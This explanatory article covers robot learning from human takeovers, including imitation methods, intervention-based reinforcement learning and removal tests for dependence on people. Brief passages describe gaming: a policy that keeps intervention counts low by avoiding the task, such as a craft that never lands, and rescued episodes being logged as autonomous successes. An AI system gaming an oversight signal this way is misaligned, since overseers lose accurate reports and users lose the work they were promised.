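# Human takeovers as training data in systems that appear to improve on their own

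## What a takeover is and how it feeds a learning system

A takeover, or intervention, occurs when a person replaces a machine's action with their own while the machine is running. For example, a safety driver takes the wheel of a self-driving car, or a remote operator guides a robot's gripper back to the object it missed. Developers often record what the person did and train the next version of the machine on the recording. When a company describes such a system as improving through its own experience, part of that experience is people correcting it. The size of that part matters for judging whether the machine could keep improving, or even keep working, without them.

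Weave Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sells a stationary laundry-folding robot, the Isaac 0, for $7,999. When the robot meets a garment it cannot handle, a Weave employee elsewhere takes control for five to ten seconds, then hands it back, according to eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*. Weave promises weekly updates that will gradually reduce the need for these helpers, according to RoboHorizon's *This $8,000 Robot Folds Your Laundry... With a Little Human Help* (2026).

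*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) describes a research system named Sirius that runs such a loop. In one of its tasks, a robot arm picks up two gears and pushes each onto a shaft. A person watches throughout and, when the arm is about to go wrong, steers it with a desktop controller until the problem has passed. At every time step, the system logs the robot's observations, the action, and whether the robot or the person chose that action. A new version then trains on all the data collected so far and performs the same task. Each round of deployment ends once the person's corrections amount to a third of the original human demonstrations, so the pace of the loop depends on human input. The share of time under human control fell from round to round.

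In loops of this design, a correction improves the robot's behavior only once the next round of training is complete, as *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) points out. The paper instead proposes updating a small add-on to the policy after each corrected episode.

### Policies and the situations they reach

Versions of a system differ in their policy, the learned rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. The gear robot's policy takes camera images and joint positions as input and outputs the next arm movement.

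Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human actions. In its simplest form, training adjusts the parameters θ to maximize the average of log π_θ(a | s), where s is a recorded situation, a is the action the person took, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability the policy gives that action. Every recorded action has equal weight in this average, whether or not it worked.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to increase a numerical reward, which someone or something has to supply. In *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), robots that folded laundry and assembled boxes lost one point for every time step and many more for a failed attempt. Success ended the losses, so the policy earned a higher reward by succeeding quickly. People judged which attempts had succeeded.

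Takeovers are useful to both methods because of distribution shift, the gap between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it acts. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, give the example of a gripper that drifts slightly off an object. The human demonstrators did not drift, so no demonstration covers that position. The policy may therefore have no good next move, and one small error leads to a larger one. Imitating recordings of the robot's own failures does not fill the gap by itself, because the policy would learn to repeat its mistakes, as Physical Intelligence, the robotics company behind the laundry and box experiments, explains. In a takeover, a person takes control where the robot's error left it and demonstrates better actions from there.

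Liu and colleagues write the behaviour of the human-robot team as a single policy:

π(a | s) = I(s) · π_human(a | s) + (1 − I(s)) · π_robot(a | s)

Here I(s) is 1 when the person has control and 0 otherwise. A deployment log therefore contains the situations that the person and robot reached together. A robot on its own would reach others, including those that follow a mistake nobody stopped.

### Five kinds of human input

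People correct machines in several ways, and the records they leave differ a good deal in what a policy could learn from them.

| Input | Who starts it | What the record typically holds |
|---|---|---|
| Physical takeover | The person, or the machine by stopping and requesting one | The situation, the person's actions, the moments of handover and return |
| Disengagement | The driver or the vehicle | The switch out of autonomous mode, with time, place and a stated cause |
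| Remote advice | Usually the vehicle or robot | The request, the camera views sent with it, and the answer |
| Edit or undo | The person | The machine's output and the version the person left in place |
| Approval | The machine, by pausing before an action | The proposed action and a yes or no |

A physical takeover leaves the richest record. *OopsieRecover* (2026) logs the steps just before the person took control, the person's actions, the robot's steps after the person let go, and a label for the type of correction. The steps before the takeover are evidence of the failure, and they matter because people react late. Liu and colleagues put their operator's average delay at two seconds, or about 15 robot actions, and treated the 15 actions before each takeover as suspect.

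Robotics researchers distinguish human-gated takeovers, in which the operator decides when to step in, from robot-gated ones, in which the system requests help when a situation looks unfamiliar or risky (*Pixel-UMI* (2026) gives a short survey of both). Only a human-gated takeover is evidence that somebody noticed a problem, because a robot-gated one starts when the system's alarm goes off. In *MoE-DAgger* (2026), which is robot-gated, the robot stops when the alarm fires and holds its position until a person corrects it. The log separates these requests from safety stops by the operator and from controller faults. It also includes rejected correction attempts, which are not used for training. The corrections used for training came to 113 seconds of active human control for one pushing task and 128 seconds for another.

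"Disengagement" is a regulatory term that overlaps with "takeover." A test driver grabbing the wheel counts as both, but a vehicle can also switch itself out of autonomous mode. A report of that switch doesn't have to include how the person then drove, which is the data imitation learning requires.

Remote advice usually leaves the steering to the machine. A driverless car stopped behind a delivery van might send its camera views to an office, where a person confirms that the car may pass on the left. That confirmation can serve as a label for the situation, but it contains no steering or braking for a learning system to copy.

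Users usually correct coding assistants through edits and undos. These are implicit feedback, a training signal inferred from what users do rather than from a rating. The signal is ambiguous because a programmer who deletes a suggested function may have found a bug in it or may have changed plans. Approval carries the least information of the five. A refusal rules out one action without showing a better one, and a yes may mean that the person checked the action or that they clicked through without checking.

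A recorded correction can combine the person's action with the robot's. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) simulates people who only nudge a robot, so the recorded action is (1 − α) times the robot's choice plus α times the person's. At α = 0.3, the "human correction" in the log is 70% the robot's own action.

### One takeover, three roles

A single takeover can prevent immediate harm, supply training data, and count in a performance statistic. Takeovers play all three roles at Ultra, a company whose robots pack online orders in warehouses. In an account published by Physical Intelligence (2026), Ultra says that remote staff step in to get orders right, that these interventions generate data for the next model, and that its robots worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy.

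The roles can conflict. Suppose a folding robot drags a shirt towards the edge of the table. An operator who steps in at once saves the shirt, but nobody sees whether the robot would have recovered. The training set gains a correction for what may not have been an error, and the intervention count rises by one. An operator who waits risks a shirt on the floor, but gets a clearer record of the mistake or perhaps doesn't need to intervene at all. If the company has promised its customers fewer interventions, the operator has another reason to wait. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Physical AI* that fewer interventions may reduce cost, but withholding necessary help can undermine safety or leave the task undone.

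Rescue and data collection also conflict after the person has stepped in. A customer wants the shirt folded, so the robot should carry on once the operator lets go, but this may be worse for training. In a simulated task in *RaC* (2025), policies improved more efficiently when each episode ended right after the correction, probably because the later steps start from situations that the person and robot produced together and that the robot would not reach by itself. Operators may also keep control too long. *AutoIntervene* (2026) describes takeovers that continue past the recovery into situations the policy already handles, which dilutes the useful data.

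A policy can keep the number of interventions low without doing its job. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) gives the example of a craft that must land. The craft avoids interventions if it lands well, but also if it never goes near the ground.

### What "hidden" means

Critics sometimes say that the human labour behind autonomous machines is hidden. "Hidden" can mean at least three things, and a reader can check each separately.

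A company's public description of a robot may leave out its human operators. Weave discloses them, calling the Isaac 0 "a blend of autonomy and teleoperation", as New Atlas reported. Promotional videos are often less clear. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten robot makers' videos and found that five did not state whether the robot was acting by itself. Three claimed autonomy, one had partial labels and one was not checked. This is a small sample from a little-known outlet, and a missing label is not evidence that a person was controlling the robot.

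A company may also admit that people help but not disclose how often. Readers can check whether it has published a rate, such as interventions per load of laundry or per thousand miles. They can't work out how often corrections happen from a statement that a correction lasts "five to ten seconds."

The most serious problem is that a log may record a rescued episode as an autonomous success. If a robot folds ten shirts and a person saves four of them, a log of outcomes alone shows ten successes. Readers can check whether the reported success rate accounts for takeovers. In Sirius it does. The human-robot team completed every task, but Liu and colleagues also scored the policy separately, without human help. Their deployment data contained only episodes that ended in success, so without the takeover flags it would have shown a robot that never failed.

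### The removal test

A system can be trained on human data without depending on it. The way to test for dependence is to remove the human data, keep everything else the same, and see whether the system stops improving.

*PreferenceFlow* (2026) is a fairly clear example of human takeovers improving a robot policy. Across four tasks, mean success was 69% with no intervention episodes, 78.5% with ten per task and 90.5% with fifty, while the expert demonstrations and training settings stayed fixed. Each further batch of ten added less, from 9.5 points for the first to 1.5 for the last. The result shows that the interventions produced the gain, but other data might have produced it too, because the policy with no intervention episodes was frozen and had nothing else to learn from.

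Measuring the value of takeovers requires a control that uses other data in their place, which *AutoIntervene* includes. Across seven tasks, policies trained on targeted corrections did better than policies trained on additional full demonstrations. Because the demonstrations also came from humans, this comparison isolates the value of correcting the robot where it fails, rather than just giving it more examples. The variant in which software chose when to return control to the robot needed about 74% less recorded control time.

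The test also has to specify whose help it removes. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a robot trained by reinforcement learning reached 88% success at moving a ring and 85% at folding a towel, but 0% on both when it trained without assistance. Most of the assistance came from an automated agent, so these results don't show that the robot depended entirely on people. Removing only the agent's scripted controller also reduced success to zero.

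A system trained without corrections can still depend on other human work. Amin and colleagues trained a T-shirt-folding policy for two rounds, with 300 attempts in each, on data that contained no corrections. Throughput rose by 50%, so in this narrow sense improvement did not depend on takeovers. But people still labelled the outcomes and reset the scene between attempts, and the researchers state that the system is not fully autonomous. For box assembly, a harder task, each round combined 600 autonomous attempts with 360 that included interventions, and throughput doubled after the second round. Without a matching run that left out those 360 attempts, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the corrections.

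Some researchers define "self-improvement" more strictly. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, grade robots from L0 to L5 and place at L0 any system whose lasting changes depend on people intervening or labelling during improvement. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, apply the scale to a simulated arm controlled by a language model that rewrites its own instructions. They count only changes made without human edits during a run, and report their own edits between runs as design work. With the rewritten instructions, the arm passed 18 to 42 more of 99 unfamiliar test episodes than with the original ones. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) also reports a gain of 9 percentage points over ten simulated tasks from a robot's own attempts, and adds that a physical version would need people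 to reset the scene. Improvement without corrections is therefore possible, at least in simulation.

Deleted data can also leave effects behind. Pathak and Krishna removed one of three simulated users from a robot's training data and compared the resulting robots with the one that would have existed had that user never taken part. Deleting the user's takeovers and retraining on the rest in one pass missed that target by 1.3 times the difference that random training noise produces. Replaying the remaining sessions in their original order came as close as noise allowed. When users only nudged the robot, no method reached the target, because the other users' corrections already contained habits the robot had learned from the removed user. The same problem should arise when a developer deletes every human-controlled step from a log, because the robot's own steps after each rescue remain, and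 they begin from situations that a person created. A robot that keeps improving after such a deletion may still be drawing on human help, so the cleaner test is to run the deployment again without that help.

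## Learning from what the person did

The simplest way to use a recorded takeover is to train the robot to imitate it, like any other demonstration. But people could spend the same hours recording ordinary demonstrations, which they perform from start to finish, so supervising an unreliable robot is worth the trouble only if corrections teach it something those demonstrations leave out. Theory and experiment both suggest that corrections do, although the benefit depends heavily on how the training procedure treats the steps around each correction.

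### Why copying recordings fails on long tasks

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of running policy π, and let π\* be the expert's policy. Let ε be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's action in the situations that the expert reaches. A policy trained only on the expert's recordings then satisfies

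J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

The square appears because mistakes compound. At each of the T steps, the learner has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. Because of distribution shift, it may then go wrong at every remaining step. There are at most T remaining steps, so the extra cost is at most Tε times T, or T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is at most 10 on a 100-step task and 40 on a 200-step task.

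This is a worst case, and a policy that happens to drift back to familiar situations will do better. But the bound is tight, because on some tasks the extra error from copying does grow with the square of the task's length.

More recordings of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a policy on laps that a person drove in a kart racing game, and the policy did not improve as they added laps. Most of the laps were very similar, and they did not help the policy learn to recover from its own mistakes.

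### DAgger and its conditions

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recording.
2. That policy performs the task. For every situation it reaches, the expert supplies the action they would have taken there.
3. The new pairs of situation and action join all the earlier data, a new policy trains on the whole collection, and the procedure returns to step 2.

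In step 2, the expert labels each point with what the learner should have done, but the learner need not follow those labels and can go off course. In early rounds, the expert may also control some randomly chosen steps, so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with situations that later policies will never reach.

Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

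J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε_N + O(1)

Here ε_N is the average error of the best single policy on the situations that the successive learners reached. The factor u is the most that one departure from the expert's action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. The last term does not grow with T. If u is 1 and the error rate is again one in a thousand, doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps raises the middle term from 0.1 to 0.2.

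The improvement from T² to T depends on several conditions, the most important of which is that the task lets the expert recover from the learner's mistakes. An expert can bring a kart near the edge of the track back to its line within a few steps, which keeps u small. If a single mistake ruins everything that follows, u grows in proportion to T and the bound is quadratic again.

Some policy of the kind being trained must also match the expert across all the situations the learners reach, or ε_N will be large. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, and more rounds are needed if each supplies only a few attempts. The training method must also have "no regret", meaning that its average error over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight. The proof relies on a strongly convex loss function for this. A deep neural network's training loss is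 not convex in the network's weights, so for modern robots the theorem gives a reason to expect that corrections should help but doesn't guarantee that they will.

In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track. A second test used Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy that copied it often got stuck when it ended up against one. Policies trained with DAgger met that situation during training and learned to get out of it.

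### HG-DAgger: the person decides when to take over

People are poorly suited to the labelling in step 2. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) points out that a 30-second task controlled 20 times a second produces 600 situations per attempt. For each one, a person would have to estimate the exact movement the robot should have made.

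Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that drivers adjust their steering to how the car responds. If their steering has no effect, or takes effect only on randomly chosen steps, the controls seem to lag and the drivers behave differently. The labels then no longer show how they would normally drive.

HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) gives the person full control for as long as they want it. A first policy trains on ordinary demonstrations, then drives a car while an expert watches. When the expert judges that the car has entered an unsafe situation, they take the wheel, guide it back to safety and return control. Only the steps under human control enter the dataset, and the next policy trains on the enlarged dataset.

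Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road where the vehicle had to weave between stationary cars about 30 metres apart. They started with 10,000 human-labelled steps and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain copying. In a test with a real car and simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and one road departure, and plain copying had one collision and six road departures. The researchers say the on-vehicle data are too limited for statistical confidence.

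DAgger's bound requires an expert label for every situation the learner reaches, but HG-DAgger has labels only for situations in which the person was driving, so it meets this requirement only in part. HG-DAgger also needs a supervisor who can recognise danger and react quickly, and Kelly and colleagues say it is unsuitable where people cannot do that.

HG-DAgger is still used. *DeMaVLA* (2026), which describes a clothes-folding model, records corrections only while the operator has control and treats a falling intervention rate as a sign that fewer corrections are needed. Many recent papers call any such procedure "DAgger", although nobody labels the robot's own steps.

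### Intervention-weighted regression

A policy trained without the robot's steps may behave quite differently from the one the person was correcting, and so make new mistakes in places where no corrections exist. Mandlekar and colleagues therefore keep both the robot's steps and the person's but give the person's more weight, a method they call intervention-weighted regression (IWR). Half of each training batch comes from steps under human control and half from steps under robot control, regardless of how many of each the log contains.

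Suppose a log contains 1,000 time steps, and a human is in control for 40 of them. Without weighting, the human steps make up 4% of the training signal. Raising their share to half gives each human step a weight of 0.5 / 0.04 = 12.5, and each robot step a weight of 0.5 / 0.96, or about 0.52. One human step then counts 24 times as much as one robot step, which is the ratio of 960 to 40. As takeovers become rarer, each one has more influence on the next policy, and this weighting increases the influence of clumsy corrections as much as good ones.

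Takeovers get extra weight because people tend to step in at what Mandlekar and colleagues call bottlenecks, where only a precise sequence of movements works, such as when fitting a coffee pod into its holder. The takeover shows where the bottleneck is and one way through it. Similarly, *PathTime-VLA* (2026) reports that corrections helped most in an insertion task that required precise contact, and not necessarily in the longest task.

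Mandlekar and colleagues tested IWR on two simulated tasks in which operators steered a robot arm by moving a smartphone. Each operator began with 30 demonstrations and then supervised three rounds. Every method received about the same number of additional human-controlled steps.

| Training data and method | Threading a rod through a ring (one operator) | Loading a coffee machine (three operators) |
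|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Additional full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Takeovers and robot steps, unweighted | 74.7% | not reported |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

These success rates are somewhat inflated because each comes from the best-performing saved version of a training run, but that applies to every row. On the threading task, takeovers outperformed ordinary demonstrations only when the training procedure both kept the robot's steps and reweighted the data. When the researchers applied IWR to the takeovers collected for HG-DAgger, success was again 87.3%, so differences in the recordings do not explain the result.

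Collecting all the corrections in one round instead of several made no significant difference on the threading task but lowered success by about 7% on the coffee task, which has more bottlenecks. A policy that fails at the first bottleneck never reaches the later ones, so nobody can correct it there.

Results from 2026 broadly agree that training on whole recordings works better than training on the takeovers alone. In *Pixel-UMI*, where robots folded boxes and hung up jackets, two rounds of training on whole recordings raised average task progress from 6.8% to 50.7% and then 79.8%. Training on the takeovers alone raised it to 47.3% and then 69.8%. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) also found that whole recordings with extra weight on the takeovers worked better than unweighted recordings or takeovers alone. Part of the reason was specific to that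 experiment, in which the original demonstrations took place inside a cage and the corrections outside it. A policy trained on takeovers alone could exploit this irrelevant difference.

### Sirius

IWR still trains the policy to imitate the robot's last moves before a takeover, which are often the mistake itself. Sirius, the system whose deployment loop appeared earlier, addresses this by dividing the data into four classes: human demonstrations, human takeovers, the robot steps just before a takeover, and all other robot steps. Liu and colleagues train the policy to maximize the average of

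w(c) · log π_θ(a | s), with w(c) = P\*(c) / P(c)

Here c is the class of a step, P(c) is that class's actual share of the data, and P\*(c) is the share the researchers want it to have. They set P\*(c) to one half for takeovers and to zero for the steps before a takeover. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and the other robot steps get the remainder.

Suppose a log of 1,000 steps again has 40 human takeover steps, now spread over four takeovers, and 100 demonstration steps. Sirius excludes the 15 robot steps before each takeover, 60 in all.

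| Class | Steps | Share of training weight | Weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | 100 | 10% | 1 |
| Human takeover | 40 | 50% | 12.5 |
| Robot, just before a takeover | 60 | 0% | 0 |
| Robot, all other steps | 800 | 40% | 0.5 |

The 15-step cut-off is rough because it reflects the operator's average delay. It discards some good robot actions when the operator reacts faster than average and leaves in some of the mistake when the operator reacts more slowly. *RePO-VLA* (2026) likewise argues that the part of a recording that leads into a failure should not count as expert behaviour, although what follows is useful for learning to recover.

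#### What the experiments found

The Sirius experiments, first published in 2023, used two simulated tasks, fitting a nut over a peg and hanging a tool on a small hook, and two tasks on a real arm, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. Liu and colleagues compared Sirius with IWR, which collected its own takeovers. They also compared it with plain copying and an offline form of reinforcement learning, both trained on the data that Sirius had collected. The reinforcement learning method received rewards for success and for steps under human control. Each method went through three rounds.

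Working alone, the Sirius policy did better than the IWR policy in all three rounds and also outperformed the two methods that shared its data. Liu and colleagues report that its success rate was 8% higher than that of the best earlier methods in simulation and 27% higher on the real arm. The real-arm figure is less certain because it comes from one training run per method and 32 trials of the version that looked best in a short preliminary test.

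Human workload, measured as the share of time steps under human control, fell more over the rounds with Sirius than with IWR. In a series of ten gear insertions near the start, the operator took over often. By the third round, the robot worked alone most of the time, and the remaining takeovers were shorter.

Further tests on the simulated tasks supported the choice of weights. Success was highest when takeovers had half the weight and fell when they had more or less. Removing the special treatment of any one class also reduced success. In another test, Liu and colleagues limited the stored data to 500 recordings and discarded those with the fewest takeovers first. For the nut task, this kept about 15% of the data, yet the policy did at least as well as one trained on all the data and learned twice as fast. Discarding the recordings with the most takeovers worked less well.

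In a later study with 12 university students, the results depended heavily on who did the correcting. Each student gave 50 demonstrations of the nut task and then supervised 150 robot attempts. Policies trained on a single student's data succeeded between 44.8% and 72.7% of the time. Students controlled the robot for 32% of steps on average, with a range of 19% to 57%. Sirius still did better than IWR and plain copying on the students' combined data.

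### Minutes and hours of human time

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly kept these ideas but shortened the delay between a correction and its effect or applied corrections to much larger pretrained models.

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, describe PVP4Real, a method that updates the policy while the person is still supervising. It trains on equal numbers of human and robot steps, as IWR does, imitating the human steps and learning to avoid the actions that the person overrode. A four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot learned their tasks without pretraining or a reward. Each task took about seven minutes of human supervision, or 15 minutes including computing time.

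For comparison, the researchers trained a policy to copy about 2,000 steps of human demonstration, roughly the length of the whole supervised session. In a corridor, that policy drove straight in 25% of trials and avoided a moving person in 45%, while PVP4Real succeeded in 100% and 90%. When the four-legged robot had to follow a person who turned sharply, which nobody had demonstrated, copying failed in all 20 trials and PVP4Real succeeded in all 20. The two policies differed in learning method as well as in data, so these results do not show how much of the gain came from the takeovers alone.

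In a separate driving simulation, two standard reinforcement-learning methods learned almost nothing useful in 40,000 steps without help, while the methods with an expert available made progress. The expert was a trained program standing in for a person.

#### Correcting a model without retraining it

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* proposes leaving a large pretrained model unchanged and training a small network to add a correction, or residual, to each of its actions. When a person takes over, the small network learns from the difference between the person's action a_h and the action a_b that the large model would have taken.

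The obvious design, in which the small network receives a_b as an input, turns out to be a trap. If its output is Δ, its error is

Δ − (a_h − a_b) = (a_b + Δ) − a_h

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that tries to reproduce the person's whole action. A network that receives a_b as input can cancel it out, and then has to learn the entire task from a few takeovers. The paper's solution withholds a_b and supplies only the size of the intended movement. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large model alone succeeded in 57.5% of attempts. Adding the small network raised this to 95%, but success fell to 40% when the small network received a_b.

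The test on a real robot was to push three types of plug into a power strip. The base model, π0.5, had trained on five hours of demonstrations and succeeded in 3 of 30 attempts. Two hours of human takeovers raised this to 16 of 30. Adding the same two hours to the training set and retraining the whole model, as in HG-DAgger, gave 6 of 30. A reinforcement-learning method that received two hours of demonstrations and then trained on the robot succeeded in 1 of 30. The same amount of human effort therefore produced very different results depending on the procedure, though the paper did not test how π0.5 would have performed with two more hours of ordinary demonstrations.

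#### When more demonstrations stop helping

In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how demonstrations and corrections affected a robot's success at folding clothes. Success rose from 34% with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84% with 120 hours, then levelled off, at 82% with 160 hours. In a separate experiment, three rounds of corrections raised a policy's success rate from 58% to 74%, then 82%, then 93%. Operators collected more corrections for the sub-tasks at which the robot was weakest, and training mixed corrections and demonstrations in equal numbers.

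This fits the theory, since more demonstrations add little once they cover the situations an expert reaches. However, the comparison is not clean, because the corrected policy started from a broader set of demonstrations covering ten sub-tasks, and the paper does not report how many hours the corrections took.

Where researchers do report human time, they count different things. The seven minutes for PVP4Real cover the whole session, including the time a person spent only watching. Researchers describe the two hours for the plugs as takeover effort. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* reports 1 to 1.5 hours of data per round of corrections in box folding, but those recordings include the robot's own steps. Counting only corrections would understate the work of an operator who must watch for an hour to provide two minutes of them.

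#### Making corrections easier to give

Taking over can itself spoil the recording. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, work with robot hands that have 20 joints each. When the operator takes over, their fingers are rarely in the same position as the robot's, so the robot hand jumps and the first recorded movements show the two poses being matched rather than a recovery from the failure. Their system first returns the robot to a position from before the failure and shows the operator both hand poses so they can align them. It then shifts control of the hand gradually over two seconds.

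Another approach requires less from the person. In *RoboPrompt* (2026), users occasionally steer the robot, and the steered attempts become training data. Over successive rounds on three real tasks, including inserting bread and hanging a cup, success rose while the amount of steering fell or stayed about the same.

Some systems now use human corrections without training the model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can control a robot by naming target positions, but its users cannot retrain it, so *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* adds each takeover to the model's next prompt, giving only where the person took control and where they handed it back. After two or three takeovers for the same kind of failure, that failure often largely stopped. On a simulated task of attaching a camera to a tripod, success rose from 0% to 50%. The method suits tasks that a few target positions can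 describe, but the paper reports that it still cannot handle fine movements that need continuous correction.

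## Learning from the fact that the person stepped in

A person who takes over has judged that something is going wrong and chosen what to do about it. Imitation learning copies the person's correction and uses the decision to step in only to select or weight the data. But that decision is often more trustworthy than the correction, because people usually find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well. For example, an operator may see at once that a robot is about to drop a cup but respond clumsily. Several methods therefore train on the decision to step in, and some of them don't rely on the correction.

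### Penalising the step before a takeover

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, use takeovers as the only source of reward. RLIF, short for "reinforcement learning via intervention feedback", collects data much as HG-DAgger does, although the person need not steer after stepping in. The reward for each step is

r_t = −1 if the person takes over at step t + 1, and r_t = 0 otherwise

Nobody has to define success or build a detector for it. All the steps enter the dataset, and reinforcement learning is then used to find a policy that maximizes r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The highest possible total is 0, which a policy reaches if nobody ever takes over.

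The penalty falls on one step, but learning spreads it to earlier ones. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle too fast and the safety driver slams on the brakes just in time. If the car sped up 20 steps before the penalised step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, speeding up has a value of −0.99²⁰, or about −0.82. Slowing down at that point would have avoided the takeover, so it has a value of 0. The policy therefore learns to slow down early, whereas a policy that imitated the driver would learn to slam on the brakes.

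RLIF can surpass a mediocre supervisor because the policy improves by staying out of situations that lead to takeovers. The supervisor's skill at escaping from those situations therefore does not limit the policy. Bad corrections can still do harm, since they affect which situations the dataset contains. Luo and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can nevertheless reach the best policy with enough additional data, whereas imitation keeps the supervisor's faults.

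The RLIF experiments used simulated walking and hopping robots, a simulated hand manipulating a pen, and two tasks on a real robot arm, where a person supervised with a 3D mouse. On average, RLIF performed two to three times as well as the best variant of DAgger, and the gap widened as the supervisor's skill fell.

RLIF needs the supervisor to be more likely to step in after a bad action than after a good one. In the simulations, the supervisor was a program with one component for steering the robot and another for judging it. The program stepped in with a high probability, such as 0.95, when it rated its own action better than the robot's by more than a set margin. A small margin represents a supervisor who reacts to slight faults. The judging component could be much better than the steering component, just as a person can see that a robot is doing badly without being able to do the task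 themselves.

As a baseline, the researchers also simulated a supervisor who steps in at random. If every step has the same chance p of leading to a takeover, every action has an expected reward of −p, so the policy can't learn from the reward which actions are better. Real supervisors fall somewhere in between. A mistake they miss earns 0, the same as a good action, and a needless takeover penalises a robot that was doing well. A policy may also learn to avoid takeovers without doing the task, a form of gaming that a later section covers.

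### Corrections alongside a task reward

Two of the RLIF researchers later combined human takeovers with an ordinary task reward in a system called HIL-SERL (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*). Before training, they built a classifier that recognised whether the task was complete. The robot received a positive reward for completing the task and none otherwise, and takeovers carried no penalty.

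A robot that never completes the task never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. HIL-SERL estimates a function Q(s, a), the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. Each training update moves this estimate towards

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and a′ the action the policy would take there. (The full method also rewards some randomness in the policy's actions.) If every r is 0, the estimates have no successes to build on. When a person steers the robot past the difficult part and it finishes, the reward for finishing raises the estimates for the steps that led there. The policy can then find its own way through the difficult part and need not copy the person's.

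HIL-SERL stores its data in two buffers. One starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the other receives everything that happens during training. Every training batch takes half its steps from each. Corrections go into both buffers, as *UniIntervene++* explains, so the learner samples each correction step more often than each of the robot's own steps. Suppose the demonstrations contain 2,500 steps and the training buffer contains 20,000, of which 2,000 are corrections. The demonstration buffer then holds 4,500 steps, and a correction step is about 5.4 times as likely to enter a batch as one of the robot's steps. The effect resembles the weighting in IWR, but here the weight determines how often the learner revisits a step and does not train it to imitate that step.

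Luo and colleagues trained robots with one or two arms to assemble a computer motherboard, an IKEA shelf, a car dashboard and a timing belt, to flip an object in a pan, and to whip a block out of a Jenga tower. The robots succeeded nearly every time on almost all the tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training on the real robot. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as imitation policies that had the same amount of human data, and completed the task 1.8 times faster.

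The researchers call the corrections crucial, especially for tasks that a robot can hardly learn from scratch. *UniIntervene++*, from another laboratory, provides a rough check. In its experiments, HIL-SERL reached 83% at moving a ring and 75% at folding a towel. The unassisted robot mentioned earlier, which scored 0% on both tasks, trained with HIL-SERL's predecessor, SERL. That method uses demonstrations but no corrections, and without help the robot hardly ever produced a success to learn from.

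The help was also extensive. Across five tasks in that laboratory, a person controlled the robot for 54% of HIL-SERL's training steps. Operators are supposed to step in less as the policy improves, and 54% is close to the average if human control fell steadily from all the steps to almost none. For towel folding, the average was 77%. If control fell steadily from 100% there, the person was still steering about half the time at the end of training. This is only a plausible reading, because a sudden drop near the end would give the same average.

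### Labelling each step as good or bad

Recap, the method behind Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6 model, also combines corrections with reinforcement learning, but on a much larger pretrained model and in separate rounds. After each round of data collection, Amin and colleagues label every step positive or negative. The model then trains on all the steps, with the label as part of its text input. When the robot works, the input always contains the positive label, so the model produces the kind of action it has learned to associate with good results.

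The person's steps during a takeover always get the positive label. The robot's steps get theirs from a value function, a second network that predicts how many steps remain until the task is done. The advantage of an action compares that prediction with what followed:

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(situation after N steps) − V(situation now)

Each step subtracts one point, V is the predicted total of future rewards, and N is 50 steps, or about one second of movement. If the value function first predicts 400 more steps, V is −400. If it predicts 330 more after the next 50, the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, because the robot is 20 steps ahead of the forecast. If the robot fumbles and the new prediction is 380, the advantage is −30. Steps whose advantage is above a threshold get the positive label. The researchers generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from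 the robot's attempts passes. For T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they set it so that only about 10% passes.

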